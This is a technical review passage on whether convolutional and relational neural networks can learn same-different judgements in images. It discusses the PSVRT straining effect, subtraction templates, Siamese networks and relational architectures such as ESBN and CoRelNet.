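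Three settings control how much the images vary: the width of the items, the width of the area where they can appear, and the number of items. The network always receives a grid 180 pixels wide, with smaller images centred in blank space. Changing the image size therefore changes the range of possible positions without changing the architecture.

The network in this experiment was a smaller version of the four-layer SVRT network, with 256 units in each fully connected layer instead of 1,024. Kim and colleagues chose it because it could easily learn both tasks with two items, each four pixels wide, in an image 60 pixels wide. They then varied one setting at a time. Item width ranged from 3 to 7 pixels, image width from 30 to 180, and the number of items from two to six. For each combination of settings and task, they trained the network ten times, each time from new random weights and on 20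 million images.

They recorded the network's accuracy after every 200,000 images and averaged these values to get the area under the learning curve, or ALC:

$$\text{ALC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the accuracy at check $t$, and 20 million images give $T = 100$ checks. A network that guesses throughout scores 0.5. One that guesses for the first 2 million images and is perfect from then on scores (10 × 0.5 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 0.95. If it guesses for the first 8 million instead, it scores 0.8. But a network that quickly reaches 80 per cent accuracy and stays there also scores about 0.8, so the measure combines how soon a network learns with how well.

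On the spatial task, the network began to learn at once in every run and soon approached 100 per cent accuracy, whatever the settings. On the same-different task, accuracy either never left chance or stayed there for a while, then jumped suddenly and levelled off. Kim and colleagues counted a run as having learned if its accuracy passed 55 per cent. Among the runs that learned, the average ALC fell from about 0.95 to 0.8 as the images grew larger or contained more items, because the final accuracy was lower. With images more than 60 pixels wide, over half the runs never learned.

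The average leaves out those failures, so it understates the decline. If six of ten runs stay at chance and the other four average 0.8, the average for all ten is 0.62.

Kim and colleagues call this decline the straining effect. Greater variety in the images does not explain it alone. There are 512 possible patterns for an item three pixels wide and about 560 trillion for one seven pixels wide, yet larger items did no visible harm. Widening the image from 60 to 180 pixels increases variety much less, raising the number of ways to place two four-pixel items from about 5 million to about 490 million. Kim and colleagues attribute the different effects of item size and image size to the way the networks compare positions.

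They also tried two larger networks. One had twice as many filters in each convolutional layer and four times as many units in each fully connected layer, and the other had twice as many convolutional layers. Both showed the same trend. The larger networks were generally more accurate when they learned, but they more often failed to start learning than the original network did.

The detail lost in pooling is unlikely to explain why larger images are harder. This loss should do the most harm in the smallest images, where the items are closest together, but the network did best on those. Pooling can also misalign the features of identical shapes, but this cannot explain the effect of image size, because an image 30 pixels wide already allows every possible alignment with the network's 16-pixel steps.

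PSVRT supports the premise much better than the SVRT does, because it asks both questions about the same images. The two questions still differ in more than the relation they ask about. A program can answer the spatial question about a two-item image without detecting that there are two items, by measuring whether the black and white pixels are more spread out across columns or across rows. If the items' centres are $d_x$ columns and $d_y$ rows apart, the variance across columns exceeds the variance across rows by $(d_x^2 - d_y^2)/4$, and the sign of this difference gives the answer. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues similarly suggest that networks can often solve spatial problems by simple pattern matching.

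This shortcut fits the binding explanation, according to which networks should do well when they can avoid separating objects. But it means the experiment compares sameness with a relation that a network can judge without separating them. A better comparison would be a spatial question that a network can't answer from the overall spread of the pixels, such as whether one particular item is above another.

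### Hard to learn or impossible to represent?

Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on the training images and had no separate test set. This matters less than usual because the program made new images throughout training. With two items four pixels wide in an image 60 pixels wide, there are more than 300 billion possible "same" images, and a network is trained on far less than 0.01% of them. Its training accuracy is therefore close to what an in-distribution test would show. But each network was trained on only one combination of image settings, so the experiment didn't test whether a network trained on small images could also judge large ones.

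In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, a shorter account of the same two experiments, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) conclude that the networks solve same-different tasks by rote memorisation. They can't mean that the networks store whole images, because there are far too many to store. They suggest more specifically that the networks learn separate features for different arrangements of the items, which the experiment tests only indirectly.

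The data from Kim and colleagues don't establish their further claim that visual relations can quickly exceed what feedforward networks can represent. Often, some of the ten runs under the same settings learned the task while others stayed at chance, even though all ten had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights and training images. If one run succeeds, suitable weights exist, and the other runs failed to find them. The results from larger networks also suggest that capacity was not the problem, since a shortage of it would not explain why these networks failed to start learning more often. The lower final accuracy in large images might reflect a limit on capacity, since larger networks did improve on it, but it might also mean that 20 million images were too few.

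The training settings could also matter. Kim and colleagues picked the network because it worked at 60 pixels, and most runs began to fail just above that size. They used the same learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step, for all the conditions. A different rate or starting point might have moved the limit, but that alone probably wouldn't have removed the gap between the two tasks.

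Better training can greatly improve results on the pentomino task. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved it with 100 per cent accuracy, using a small fully connected network and no hints. They trained it on 486,000 images with several newer techniques, including batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. With 80,000 images, the largest number in Gülçehre and Bengio's main comparison, the error rate was 1 per cent. Ramapuram and Webb's network had 98.5 per cent fewer weights than the one Gülçehre and Bengio had designed for the task. They also trained a copy of that older network for more than 1,000 passes through the data, and it too began to make progress.

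Ramapuram and Webb then made a harder task. Each image contains eight symbols of up to four types, and the network must judge whether they can all be divided into pairs of the same type. After as many as 100 million training images, a convolutional network with 34 layers averaged 79 per cent and two other well-known ones stayed at chance. Their own network, TypeNet, reached 100 per cent. It measures how well each place in the image matches a set of learned types and adds up the results over the whole image, so it doesn't need to keep the symbols apart. This works because the types are few and fixed, as with the apples and pears. It would be much less useful for new random curves.

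The order of training can also matter. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues describe in their review an experiment in which networks had to judge whether pawns stood in the same positions on two chessboards. When only one pawn was out of place, the networks learned the task only if they had first learned easier versions. After this training, GoogLeNet did quite well even when the boards appeared at random places in the image, although it had scored at chance on problem 1. It still failed when the camera angle varied. The regular grid of a chessboard probably makes the comparison easier, so the same training may not work for random curves.

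*Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non–Local Tasks* (Stabinger, Peer and Rodríguez-Sánchez, 2021) gives a theoretical argument that training alone does not explain the difficulty. Its example task is to decide whether at least half of the random black and white patches in an image are identical. If the task were to decide whether any patch is completely black, convolutional layers could summarise a region of any size in one bit. But when the task is to find identical patches, a layer that sees only part of the image cannot safely discard any pattern, because that pattern might match one elsewhere.

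Two patches of 4×4 pixels contain 32 bits of information. A layer that combines them can discard their order, which saves one bit, but it has to pass on the other 31. The next level can save one bit in 62. This proportion approaches zero in later layers, so convolutional layers can do little except encode the patches, and the fully connected layers have to compare them. Stabinger and colleagues treat that comparison as a sorting problem, because sorting puts identical patches next to each other. They use results about sorting to propose a minimum number of weights, and they argue that without attention and repeated processing the network would have to be impractically large.

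This is a good reason to expect sameness to take a lot of capacity in a convolutional network, whatever the training method. It doesn't show that the networks of 2018 were too small for PSVRT. The argument assumes that a network must keep every bit of every patch, but a network that can tolerate a few errors needs much less. Two random 4×4 patterns agree on any eight chosen pixels once in 256 times, so comparing half the pixels would be enough for more than 99 per cent accuracy on images with two items. The network would still need a lot of capacity to bring those pixels from wherever the items are to a place where it can compare them.

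## How a network can compare shapes without representing objects

Some of the networks that Kim and colleagues trained on PSVRT learned to judge sameness, at least in small images. Kim and colleagues suspect that these networks store comparisons between fixed regions of the image, suited to particular arrangements of the items, without ever representing the items as objects. If the networks instead separated the two items and then compared them, that would count against the binding explanation, because ordinary training would have supplied the supposedly missing mechanism.

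### A filter that cancels identical patterns

Kim and colleagues call such a stored comparison a subtraction template. It is a filter with one positive and one negative region, and its output is zero when both regions contain the same pattern. The template below compares two items of 2×2 pixels that lie directly side by side. (PSVRT leaves at least one blank pixel between items, but the principle is the same.)

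$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & -1 & -2 \\ 4 & 8 & -4 & -8 \end{pmatrix}$$

PSVRT codes the pixels of an item as 1 or −1 and the background as 0. Suppose the left item has 1 and −1 in its top row and −1 and 1 in its bottom row. The left half of the template gives 1 − 2 − 4 + 8 = 3. If the right item is identical, the right half gives −3 and the total is 0. If the right item has every 1 and −1 swapped, the right half gives 3 and the total is 6.

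If all the weights were 1 on the left and −1 on the right, the template would only compare the numbers of black pixels, and it would give zero for the second pair as well. Two random 4×4 patterns have equal numbers of black pixels about 14 per cent of the time. Doubling the weight from one pixel to the next avoids these false matches, because every pattern then has a different sum. Stabinger and colleagues use similar weights to show that one filter can encode a whole black-and-white patch as a single number, although standard 32-bit numbers are precise enough only for patches up to 4×4 pixels.

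One template is still not a complete detector. If the two different items swap places, the output is −6, which the network sets to zero, the same value as for identical items. It therefore needs a second template with the signs reversed. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, work out a full solution of this kind for two items $x$ and $y$, each a list of $n$ numbers. Two units handle each place in the list, and the network adds up their outputs:

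$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\max(0,\,x_i-y_i)+\max(0,\,y_i-x_i)\big]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i-y_i|$$

The network answers "same" if the total is below a threshold. If the numbers can take any value, no threshold is perfect, because two different items can always differ by less than the threshold. But in PSVRT, different patterns differ by 2 in at least one pixel, so the network makes no mistakes with a threshold of 1. Comparing two 4×4 items takes 32 such units. Blank background also gives a total of zero, so the network has to check separately that both regions contain items.

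Training does not always find this solution, even when the items are always in the same places. In *Feed-Forward Neural Networks Need Inductive Bias to Learn Equality Relations*, Weyde and Kopparti (2018) trained small fully connected networks to compare pairs of binary lists. On new pairs, the networks were right 52 per cent of the time for lists of ten numbers and 75 per cent for lists of 100. When they added ready-made units to the hidden layer to compute the absolute differences between the two lists, accuracy rose to 100 per cent at every length they tried. In *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, Kopparti and Weyde (2019) varied the number of layers, the activation function and the coding of the data, and the plain networks never got above 61 per cent. Geiger and colleagues disagree that such units are necessary. Their plain networks learned to judge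 entirely new items, provided that each item was a list of random numbers and not a list of separate properties. Whether training finds subtraction seems to depend partly on how the items are coded.

### Counting the arrangements

A template works only if each item lies in one of its regions, so the number of templates a network needs depends on where the items can be. In an image 30 pixels wide, an item four pixels wide can start in any of 27 columns and 27 rows, which makes 27² = 729 positions. The horizontal and vertical offsets between two items can each range from −26 to 26 pixels, which makes 53² = 2,809 displacements. The table gives the same counts for other settings, including cases where the items overlap.

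| Item width | Image width | Possible patterns per item | Positions per item | Displacements between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 729 | 2,809 |
| 4 | 60 | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 3,249 | 12,769 |
| 7 | 60 | 2⁴⁹ ≈ 563 trillion | 2,916 | 11,449 |
| 4 | 180 | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 31,329 | 124,609 |

The best evidence for templates is that they would explain why wider images made the task harder for the networks and wider items did not. When items widen from four to seven pixels, the number of possible patterns grows by a factor of more than eight billion, but each region of a template grows only from 16 weights to 49. The number of displacements falls slightly, because larger items have less room to move. Widening the image from 60 to 180 pixels doesn't change the number of patterns, but it multiplies the number of displacements by almost ten.

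Accuracy fell as the number of items rose from two to six, which fits the idea less well. Kim and colleagues reason that extra items should have little effect, since an image counts as "same" if any two items match, and the existing templates can detect that. Perhaps accuracy fell because six items form 15 pairs, so the network has to detect a single match among 14 mismatches. The difficulty would then lie in combining the templates' outputs, which the original proposal does not cover.

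Weight sharing greatly reduces the number of templates a network needs. A fully connected layer that reads the pixels directly would need a separate template for each pair of positions, or about 265,000 templates for the smallest images and 490 million for the largest. A convolutional filter slides across the image, so one template serves every pair of positions with the same displacement. Only half the displacements are needed, because reversing a displacement just swaps the two items. That leaves about 1,400 templates for the smallest images and 62,000 for the largest.

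The PSVRT network can't make full use of weight sharing, because a filter has to span both items to compare them. Its receptive fields reach 48 pixels, like those of the SVRT network described earlier. In an image 30 pixels wide, both items always fit inside one receptive field, but in an image 180 pixels wide, they are close enough together to fit at most 19 per cent of the time. The remaining pairs have to be compared by the fully connected layers, which share no weights between positions. Larger images may therefore be harder both because there are more displacements and because more pairs are too far apart for a shared filter to span. Results from the deeper network that Kim and colleagues tried don't show which matters more, since its receptive fields are still only 63 pixels wide.

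Stabinger and colleagues estimate what comparison in fully connected layers would cost for their own task, with patches of 8×8 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. At most 784 such patches fit in the image. If some other mechanism has already picked them out, sorting them takes about 18.4 million weights. Without such a mechanism, the network has to sort the contents of all 46,656 possible positions, and they put the cost at 65.3 billion weights. (Their formula actually gives about 104 billion for the 16 sorting layers they assume.)

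Large images should be hard because of these counts, but the networks cannot be storing one template for every arrangement. The PSVRT network learned the task in images 60 pixels wide, which allow more than 6,000 displacements even after halving. Its last convolutional layer has only 64 filters, and each fully connected layer has only 256 units. Either each unit takes part in many comparisons or the templates are much coarser than single pixels. In their 2020 review, Ricci and colleagues favour coarse templates, with the network subtracting features at two rough locations. The last feature maps for a 180-pixel image have 81 positions, which still make 3,240 pairs.

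The number of possible displacements grows with the square of the image's width, and the number of pairs of positions with its fourth power. This is slower than the exponential growth in arrangements that the 2018 paper by Ricci and colleagues describes. *Exploring the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture* (2023) suggests that a network can learn the task as long as the number of configurations stays within its memory capacity. But the results from the wider PSVRT network are evidence against a simple shortage of capacity. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* also reports success with a different kind of training, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on storage.

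### What pooling discards

A network can subtract one item's features from another's only if it keeps them in separate places, and pooling tends to merge them. Suppose a network keeps only the strongest response of each filter across the whole image, as the top of Riesenhuber and Poggio's model does. Three filters respond to a certain shape with strengths 5, 3 and 2. An image of one such shape and an image of two identical copies both produce the code 5, 3, 2, so no later layer can distinguish them.

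Replacing one copy with a different shape, whose responses are 4, 6 and 1, changes the code to 5, 6, 2. But two copies of a third shape, with responses 5, 6 and 2, would give the same code, and the right answer for that image is "same" rather than "different". Adding the responses instead of taking the largest would distinguish one copy from two, but summed codes can be ambiguous too, as the example of corners and notches showed.

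The PSVRT network pools over small windows, so it loses much less than this when the items are far apart. The example is more useful for showing what the architecture is for. Ricci and colleagues describe a 40-year effort in machine vision to build features that respond to a category of object regardless of position, lighting and pose. They suggest that recognising two things as the same after a movement or rotation is quite different from recognising that both belong to one category, as two different labradors do.

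### Comparing every pair of locations

If a plain network has to learn the same comparison over and over for different places, an obvious remedy is to build the comparison in once. The relation network does this. It was the work of Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, and it takes the output of a set of convolutional layers and computes

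$$\mathrm{RN}(O)=f_\phi\Big(\sum_{i,j} g_\theta(o_i,o_j)\Big)$$

Each $o_i$ is the list of numbers at one position in the last feature maps, plus that position's coordinates. The function $g_\theta$ is a small fully connected network that compares two of these lists, and $f_\phi$ is another that turns the sum of all the comparisons into an answer. The subscripts stand for the learned weights. In the main experiment, four convolutional layers with a stride of two reduce an image 128 pixels wide to a grid of about 8×8. That gives 64 positions and 64² = 4,096 ordered pairs, including each position paired with itself. The relation network uses the same $g_\theta$ for every pair, whereas an ordinary fully connected network would have to learn 4,096 copies of it.

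Santoro and colleagues call the $o_i$ "objects", but deliberately leave open what each one represents. As in the SVRT network, a position may hold background, part of an item or several items. If two small items share a receptive field, $g_\theta$ gets both in a single list and has no separate descriptions to compare.

The network nevertheless correctly answered 95.5 per cent of the questions in CLEVR, a test about computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. People scored 92.6 per cent, and the best earlier system with the same training information scored 68.5 per cent. On a simpler test called Sort-of-CLEVR, with six coloured squares and circles in each image, the network got more than 94 per cent of the relational questions right, while a convolutional network with ordinary fully connected layers got 63 per cent. Santoro and colleagues took these results to mean that training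 had led the convolutional layers to produce useful, object-like representations.

Kim and colleagues were not convinced by the evidence from Sort-of-CLEVR. It has only 12 kinds of item, two shapes in six colours, so a network needs fewer than four bits to identify one, compared with 16 bits for a 4×4 pattern in PSVRT. The questions also concern single attributes, such as how many objects have the same shape as the green one, and none is about whether two items match in every respect.

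They therefore trained a relation network to judge whether two Sort-of-CLEVR items had both the same shape and the same colour. They made 12 training sets, each leaving out one combination of shape and colour. The set without cyan squares, for example, still included cyan circles and green squares. The network's average accuracy on the training images passed 80 per cent within 50,000 examples and rose to around 90 per cent, but its accuracy on images with the missing combination stayed at chance.

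This result is strong evidence that the network had not learned a general rule for sameness, but its training did little to encourage one. With 11 kinds of item there are only 11 matching pairs, which a network could memorise. If half the test images are "same", a network that answers "different" to every pair it has not memorised will score exactly 50 per cent on new items.

The shortcut in this experiment also differs from the one Kim and colleagues propose for PSVRT, a subtraction template that works for any pattern, including new ones, but only in certain arrangements. The relation network here failed on a new item, whatever its position. Neither shortcut is an abstract rule, and which one a network learns may depend on whether there are few enough items to memorise.

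In their other test, Kim and colleagues trained a relation network on PSVRT, with two items four pixels wide. They restored the larger layer sizes that Santoro and colleagues used for Sort-of-CLEVR, with up to 2,000 units per layer in $g_\theta$, and again ran it ten times on 20 million images per condition. The result resembled that of the plain networks. As the images grew, fewer runs learned the task and those that did were less accurate, until at 180 pixels none learned it.

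The layer sizes help to explain why. This network has four convolutional layers with 5×5 filters and strides of 3, 3, 2 and 2, so by the formula given earlier its receptive fields are

$$1+4\,(1+3+9+18)=125$$

pixels wide. Each "object" covers about half the area of the largest images, and neighbouring ones begin 36 pixels apart, so they overlap heavily. Two identical items are sure to produce the same numbers, shifted along the grid, only if their displacement is a multiple of 36 pixels in both directions. That applies to roughly one displacement in 1,300. For the others, the convolutional layers have to learn to describe a pattern in the same way wherever it falls within the window.

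So the failure is stronger evidence against pairwise comparison on a coarse grid than against pairwise comparison in general. A finer grid would make it easier to isolate each item, but it would also create many more pairs to compare. With one position every four pixels, a 180-pixel image would have 2,025 positions and 4.1 million pairs. Santoro and colleagues acknowledge that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of positions, and suggest that attention could filter out the unimportant pairs. To do this well, a network would have to pick out the positions that contain items, which is already close to finding the objects.

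### Do trained networks contain templates?

The evidence that convolutional networks use subtraction templates comes from learning curves. Kim and colleagues inferred this strategy because it would be hurt by larger images but not by larger items, and they did not report looking for it in the trained weights. They call it a working hypothesis. Ricci and colleagues, two of whom had helped propose it, later described it as speculation that future experiments should test explicitly. No such test on a convolutional network seems to have appeared since.

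The closest evidence comes from a simpler kind of network. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, studied fully connected networks with one hidden layer. They first built a solution by hand from four hidden units. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sums of the numbers that describe each item, these units together compute

$$f=|s_1+s_2|-\rho\,|s_1-s_2|$$

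and the network answers "same" when $f$ is positive. For identical items, the subtraction cancels and $f = 2|s_1|$. For different items made of random numbers, the answer is right with probability $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\rho$, which is about 94 per cent when $\rho$ is 10 and 99.4 per cent when it is 100. The part with $\rho$ is a pair of subtraction templates with opposite signs.

They then trained networks on a version of PSVRT with a fixed set of patterns and tested them on new ones. The results depended on a setting they call richness, which controls how far training changes the network's internal responses. Rich networks learned from fewer patterns, and their accuracy on new ones stayed perfect as the images grew. Networks whose internal responses barely changed were less accurate in larger images.

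Tong and Pehlevan displayed the weights of a rich network and found the structure Kim and colleagues had guessed at. In units that counted towards "different", some image regions had exactly the opposite weights to others, while in units that counted towards "same", all regions had matching weights. The other networks had no visible structure of this kind. This shows that ordinary training can produce subtraction templates, and that these templates can handle patterns absent from the training data.

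A network could use fewer templates than there are arrangements. In the displayed images, an item could appear in four places, which make six pairs. A unit with positive weights in two places and negative weights in the other two is a template for the four pairs that combine a positive place with a negative one. Three such units, one for each way of splitting the places, cover every pair twice.

But Tong and Pehlevan's task was easier because its items always fell into the squares of a fixed grid, so two possible positions never partly overlapped. In the original PSVRT, an item can move by a single pixel, and a weight that suited its old position then lines up with the wrong pixel of the item. The success of rich networks in larger images therefore doesn't show that they would avoid the straining effect when items can appear anywhere.

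The two groups also draw opposite conclusions from much the same structure. Kim and colleagues regard templates as a sign that a network has not learned the rule, while Tong and Pehlevan treat opposite-signed weights as a representation of the concept of difference. Both views are partly right, because a template works regardless of which pattern the items have, as a concept of sameness should, but still depends on where the items are.

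That tie to location would be the best thing to test in a convolutional network. Researchers could train one on PSVRT, leaving out certain displacements between the two items, then test it on familiar patterns at those displacements. A network that relies on a separate template for each displacement should fail there, while one that represents the two items as objects should hardly be affected, since the distance between them doesn't determine whether they match.

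## What changes when the objects are separated for the network

If plain networks fail to judge sameness because they never divide the image into objects, they should do much better when the objects are already separated. Kim and colleagues tested this with PSVRT. They split each image by hand into one image per item, keeping each item in its original place on a blank background. Each of these images went through its own copy of the convolutional layers from their earlier experiment. The network then joined the final feature maps from all the copies into one list, and fully connected layers gave the answer. A network that passes each item through a copy of the same layers is called a Siamese network, a design that dates to a 1993 system for verifying signatures.

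Separating the objects made the task easy. The Siamese network learned to judge sameness within 5 million training images at every image size, whereas the plain network had failed in more than half its runs on images wider than 60 pixels, even with 20 million. Using larger items or more of them did not hurt the Siamese network's performance either, and the gap between the same-different task and the spatial task disappeared. In informal tests, even Siamese networks with a single convolutional layer learned sameness much faster than the plain network.

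Kim and colleagues also use this result to argue that pooling did not cause the plain network's trouble. The Siamese network pools its feature maps in the same way and loses the same detail, but it still succeeds.

### What the split images supply

Kim and colleagues present the Siamese network as proof that separating objects helps, and they say that a genuine solution would have to group the features itself. But splitting the images also fixes the number of items in advance. It gives each item its own channel, so one item's features always fill the first part of the list and the other's fill the second. No filter can cover parts of two items at once, and the longer list requires more weights.

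The extra weights don't explain the improvement. For an image 180 pixels wide, the first fully connected layer has about 1.3 million weights in the plain network and 2.7 million in the Siamese one. The wider plain network that Kim and colleagues tried has more than 10 million in that layer, and it still did worse as the images grew.

Interference between items can't explain much of it either. In at least three-quarters of images 180 pixels wide, the items are too far apart for any of the plain network's 48-pixel receptive fields to touch both, so the convolutional layers already represent them in different places. Yet the plain network struggled most with these large images.

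That leaves the separate channels. Suppose a network adds up each feature over all positions in its last maps, and let $\phi(A)$ and $\phi(B)$ be the lists of totals that items $A$ and $B$ would produce on their own. In the Siamese network, a fully connected unit can use the weights $w$ for the first channel and the same weights with the opposite sign for the second:

$$y=\max\big(0,\;w\cdot\phi(A)-w\cdot\phi(B)\big)$$

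This is a subtraction template that works for every displacement, provided that an item's totals don't depend on its position, which pooling makes only roughly true. A plain network that sums its features this way gets $\phi(A)+\phi(B)$, which doesn't reveal the difference between the two items. To subtract one item from the other, the network has to give different signs to different positions, which ties the comparison to particular locations.

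In large images, then, the plain network's main difficulty is probably bringing the two objects' descriptions together so that later layers can compare them, more than keeping them apart. This fits the broad account of binding from Greff and colleagues, who blame the fixed routing of information, better than it fits the simpler idea that the network fails to detect the boundaries between objects.

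One way to check would be to keep both items in a single image but give them different colours. The colours would mark which pixels belong together, but both items would still go through the same channel. If a plain network then learned the task in large images, marking the items would be enough.

### Unfamiliar drawings with the objects already separated

Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on new patterns from the same program, so their experiment doesn't show whether a Siamese network can judge sameness in an unfamiliar style of drawing. Puebla and Bowers tested this in the last of their six simulations, using ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, convolutional networks with 50 and 152 layers. Each object had its own image. The same ResNet processed both images and averaged each feature over all positions to produce one list of numbers per object. The network then joined the two lists and passed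 them through two more layers to reach an answer.

Puebla and Bowers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen "same" example above a randomly chosen "different" one. Chance performance is 0.5. They call values of 0.9 or more outstanding, from 0.8 to 0.9 excellent, from 0.7 to 0.8 acceptable, and anything lower poor.

Both networks were first trained only on irregular polygons. They scored above 0.9 on new irregular polygons, but were only acceptable on arrows and poor on two styles called "scrambled" and "lines". ResNet-152 was also poor on outlines in random colours. Separating the objects may have helped somewhat, since a ResNet-50 trained on whole images had been poor on arrows. But that network was trained on the curves of problem 1 rather than on polygons, so the comparison is loose.

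The two styles on which both networks did badly, scrambled and lines, require a network to notice how the parts of a shape are arranged, because the shapes in a "different" pair have nearly the same parts. In a "different" pair from the scrambled set, one shape consists of pieces of the other, moved around. In the lines set, each shape is a pair of open squares joined at the side, and the shapes in a "different" pair are mirror images. The training polygons rarely required attention to arrangement, since the program drew the two polygons in a "different" pair separately. Averaging features over positions also discards some information about arrangement, although the deepest features of a ResNet cover so much of the image that they could retain some of it.

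These failures may therefore come from poor representations of single objects. Even when two shapes are perfectly separated, a network can represent a shape and its scrambled version almost identically. No later comparison, however good, would then distinguish them.

Puebla and Bowers then trained the Siamese networks on all nine styles they had added to problem 1 and tested them on four new ones: rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. The Siamese networks did better on the new styles than networks trained on whole images, though still not perfectly, and performance on connected squares rose from poor to excellent. This is good evidence that separation helps with unfamiliar drawings, because the whole-image networks had trained on the same nine styles plus the curves of problem 1, and had made twice as many passes through the data. The whole-image networks had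 also learned a second task, judging the objects' relative positions.

*Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties* (Kellman, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker generalisation. The study used a Siamese, or twin, network built from two copies of the photograph classifier AlexNet. Pairs of objects could match or differ in colour, texture or shape. In each condition one of these properties was irrelevant, and a "same" pair could match on either of the other two. The network learned best when shape was irrelevant, whereas people learned better when shape mattered. The network was right 62 per cent of the time on new colours and textures, and no more than 55 per cent on any other test of new values. People scored about 80 per cent.

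In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a single AlexNet trained on whole images did about as badly, with 82 per cent accuracy on the 20 shapes it had trained on but 58 per cent on new shapes of the same kind. Giving each object its own channel therefore produced no clear gain, though the two tasks differ too much for a precise comparison. The rule in the twin-network experiment is also more complicated than identity, because objects that clearly differ in one relevant property can still count as "same". The poor results with shape still support the suspicion that the network's descriptions of individual objects are part of the problem.

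Separating the input can also leave harder relations unsolved. Stabinger and colleagues discuss networks trained on puzzles that require choosing the panel that completes a pattern. The networks received each panel as a separate image, which Stabinger and colleagues regard as equivalent to an external attention mechanism. A simple convolutional network chose correctly 33 per cent of the time, while a network that received only the answer options did so 22 per cent of the time. However, a single panel can contain several shapes, so the objects were not fully separated.

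### A missing role or a missing comparison?

Puebla and Bowers conclude that separating the objects is necessary but not sufficient for learning sameness. Their results show that it isn't sufficient for the networks they tested. They suggest that role binding might also be needed. But roles matter little for sameness, and a Siamese network already has separate places for the first and second items, so it isn't obvious what more elaborate roles would add.

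Puebla and Bowers support their doubts about separation by citing *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020). The paper describes an experiment with 100 written characters, each in its own image 32 pixels wide. A convolutional encoder converted each character into 128 numbers, and one of several other networks then judged whether two characters were the same. The test used only characters absent from training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the networks.

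| Characters in training | Training problems | LSTM | Relation network | Transformer | ESBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,900 | 99.97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 420 | 96.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 40 | 69.4 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 54.8 | 66.8 | 72.3 | 100 |

Puebla and Bowers describe the LSTM, a network that reads items one at a time and keeps a running memory, as having failed on new items. It did fail after training on two or five characters, but after training on 15, it was right almost 97 per cent of the time on characters it had never processed before. These results are better evidence that separating the objects helps a lot than that it is insufficient. The characters were simple, though, and didn't move around within their images.

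All the networks in the table also had help from a step called temporal context normalisation. For each feature, this step subtracts the average over the items in a problem and divides by their standard deviation. If a feature has the values $a$ and $b$ for the two items, the average is $(a+b)/2$ and the standard deviation is $|a-b|/2$. The first item's value becomes

$$\frac{a-(a+b)/2}{|a-b|/2}=\frac{a-b}{|a-b|}$$

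which is 1 or −1 whenever the values differ. If they are equal, the numerator is zero, and a small constant in the denominator makes the result zero too. Two identical items therefore both become lists of zeros, apart from any later rescaling, so the normalisation does most of the comparison itself. Without it, the relation network's accuracy after training on 15 characters fell from 100 to 53 per cent and the LSTM's from 97 to 86 per cent.

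Webb and colleagues designed the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) to bind items to roles. Its controller produces a label for each role, and a memory stores each label with the description of an item. When a new item arrives, the network compares the item's description with those in memory and sends the controller the label of the closest match, with a confidence value that reflects how close the match is. The controller never receives the descriptions, so what it learns can't depend on particular characters.

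The ESBN's perfect scores are not strong evidence for role binding, because the roles contribute nothing to its decision in the same-different task. When the second item arrives, the memory contains only the first, so the controller gets the same label back whether or not the items match. Only the confidence value depends on whether they match. Webb and colleagues found that removing this value impaired the ESBN on this task but not on two others, where finding the closest match is enough. Without normalisation, the ESBN stayed at chance however many characters it trained on, although they note that other training settings might have helped.

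*On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022) removes the roles altogether. Its network, CoRelNet, measures the similarity between each pair of items and passes only the table of similarities to its final layers. After training on pentominoes, it was right 94.7 per cent of the time about shapes built from six squares, compared with 60.9 per cent for the ESBN. A transformer, which has no role labels and is not restricted to similarities, reached 96.3 per cent. Reducing each pair to one similarity makes it harder to report separately whether colour and shape match. On a task that required this, CoRelNet scored 47.2 per cent and the transformer 89.1 per cent.

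These experiments suggest that the Siamese networks lack a ready-made comparison more than a set of roles. When a network joins two descriptions and feeds them to ordinary layers, nothing links the weight for a feature in the first description to the weight for the same feature in the second. If a feature never occurs in training, its weights may never become useful, and a new item with that feature can produce an unpredictable answer. An inner product avoids this because it has no weights to learn. It multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two descriptions and adds up the results. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) recommends inner products because they keep the comparison separate from the description of the objects. This separation leaves training with fewer possible solutions to search.

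As Gülçehre and Bengio found with pentominoes, comparison can be hard to learn even when the objects come with perfect descriptions. In *SpatialSim*, Teodorescu, Hofmann and Oudeyer (2022) gave networks ten numbers for each object, covering its shape, colour, size, position and orientation. The networks had to judge whether two arrangements of objects were the same after any shift, rotation or change of size. In early tests, even with only three objects per arrangement, some runs learned the task and others stayed at chance, as on PSVRT. The networks learned reliably when the arrangements could shift and change size but not rotate. Poor segregation could not have caused the failed runs, because the networks received each object's description separately.

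### Does comparison require separation?

Puebla and Bowers say that separating the objects is "clearly" a necessary step, although they accept that some convolutional network might manage without doing so explicitly. Their Siamese simulation can't show whether separation is necessary, because every network in it received separated objects. The evidence that it is comes from their other simulations, in which networks trained on whole images failed on unfamiliar styles, but those failures don't show that every other network would fail.

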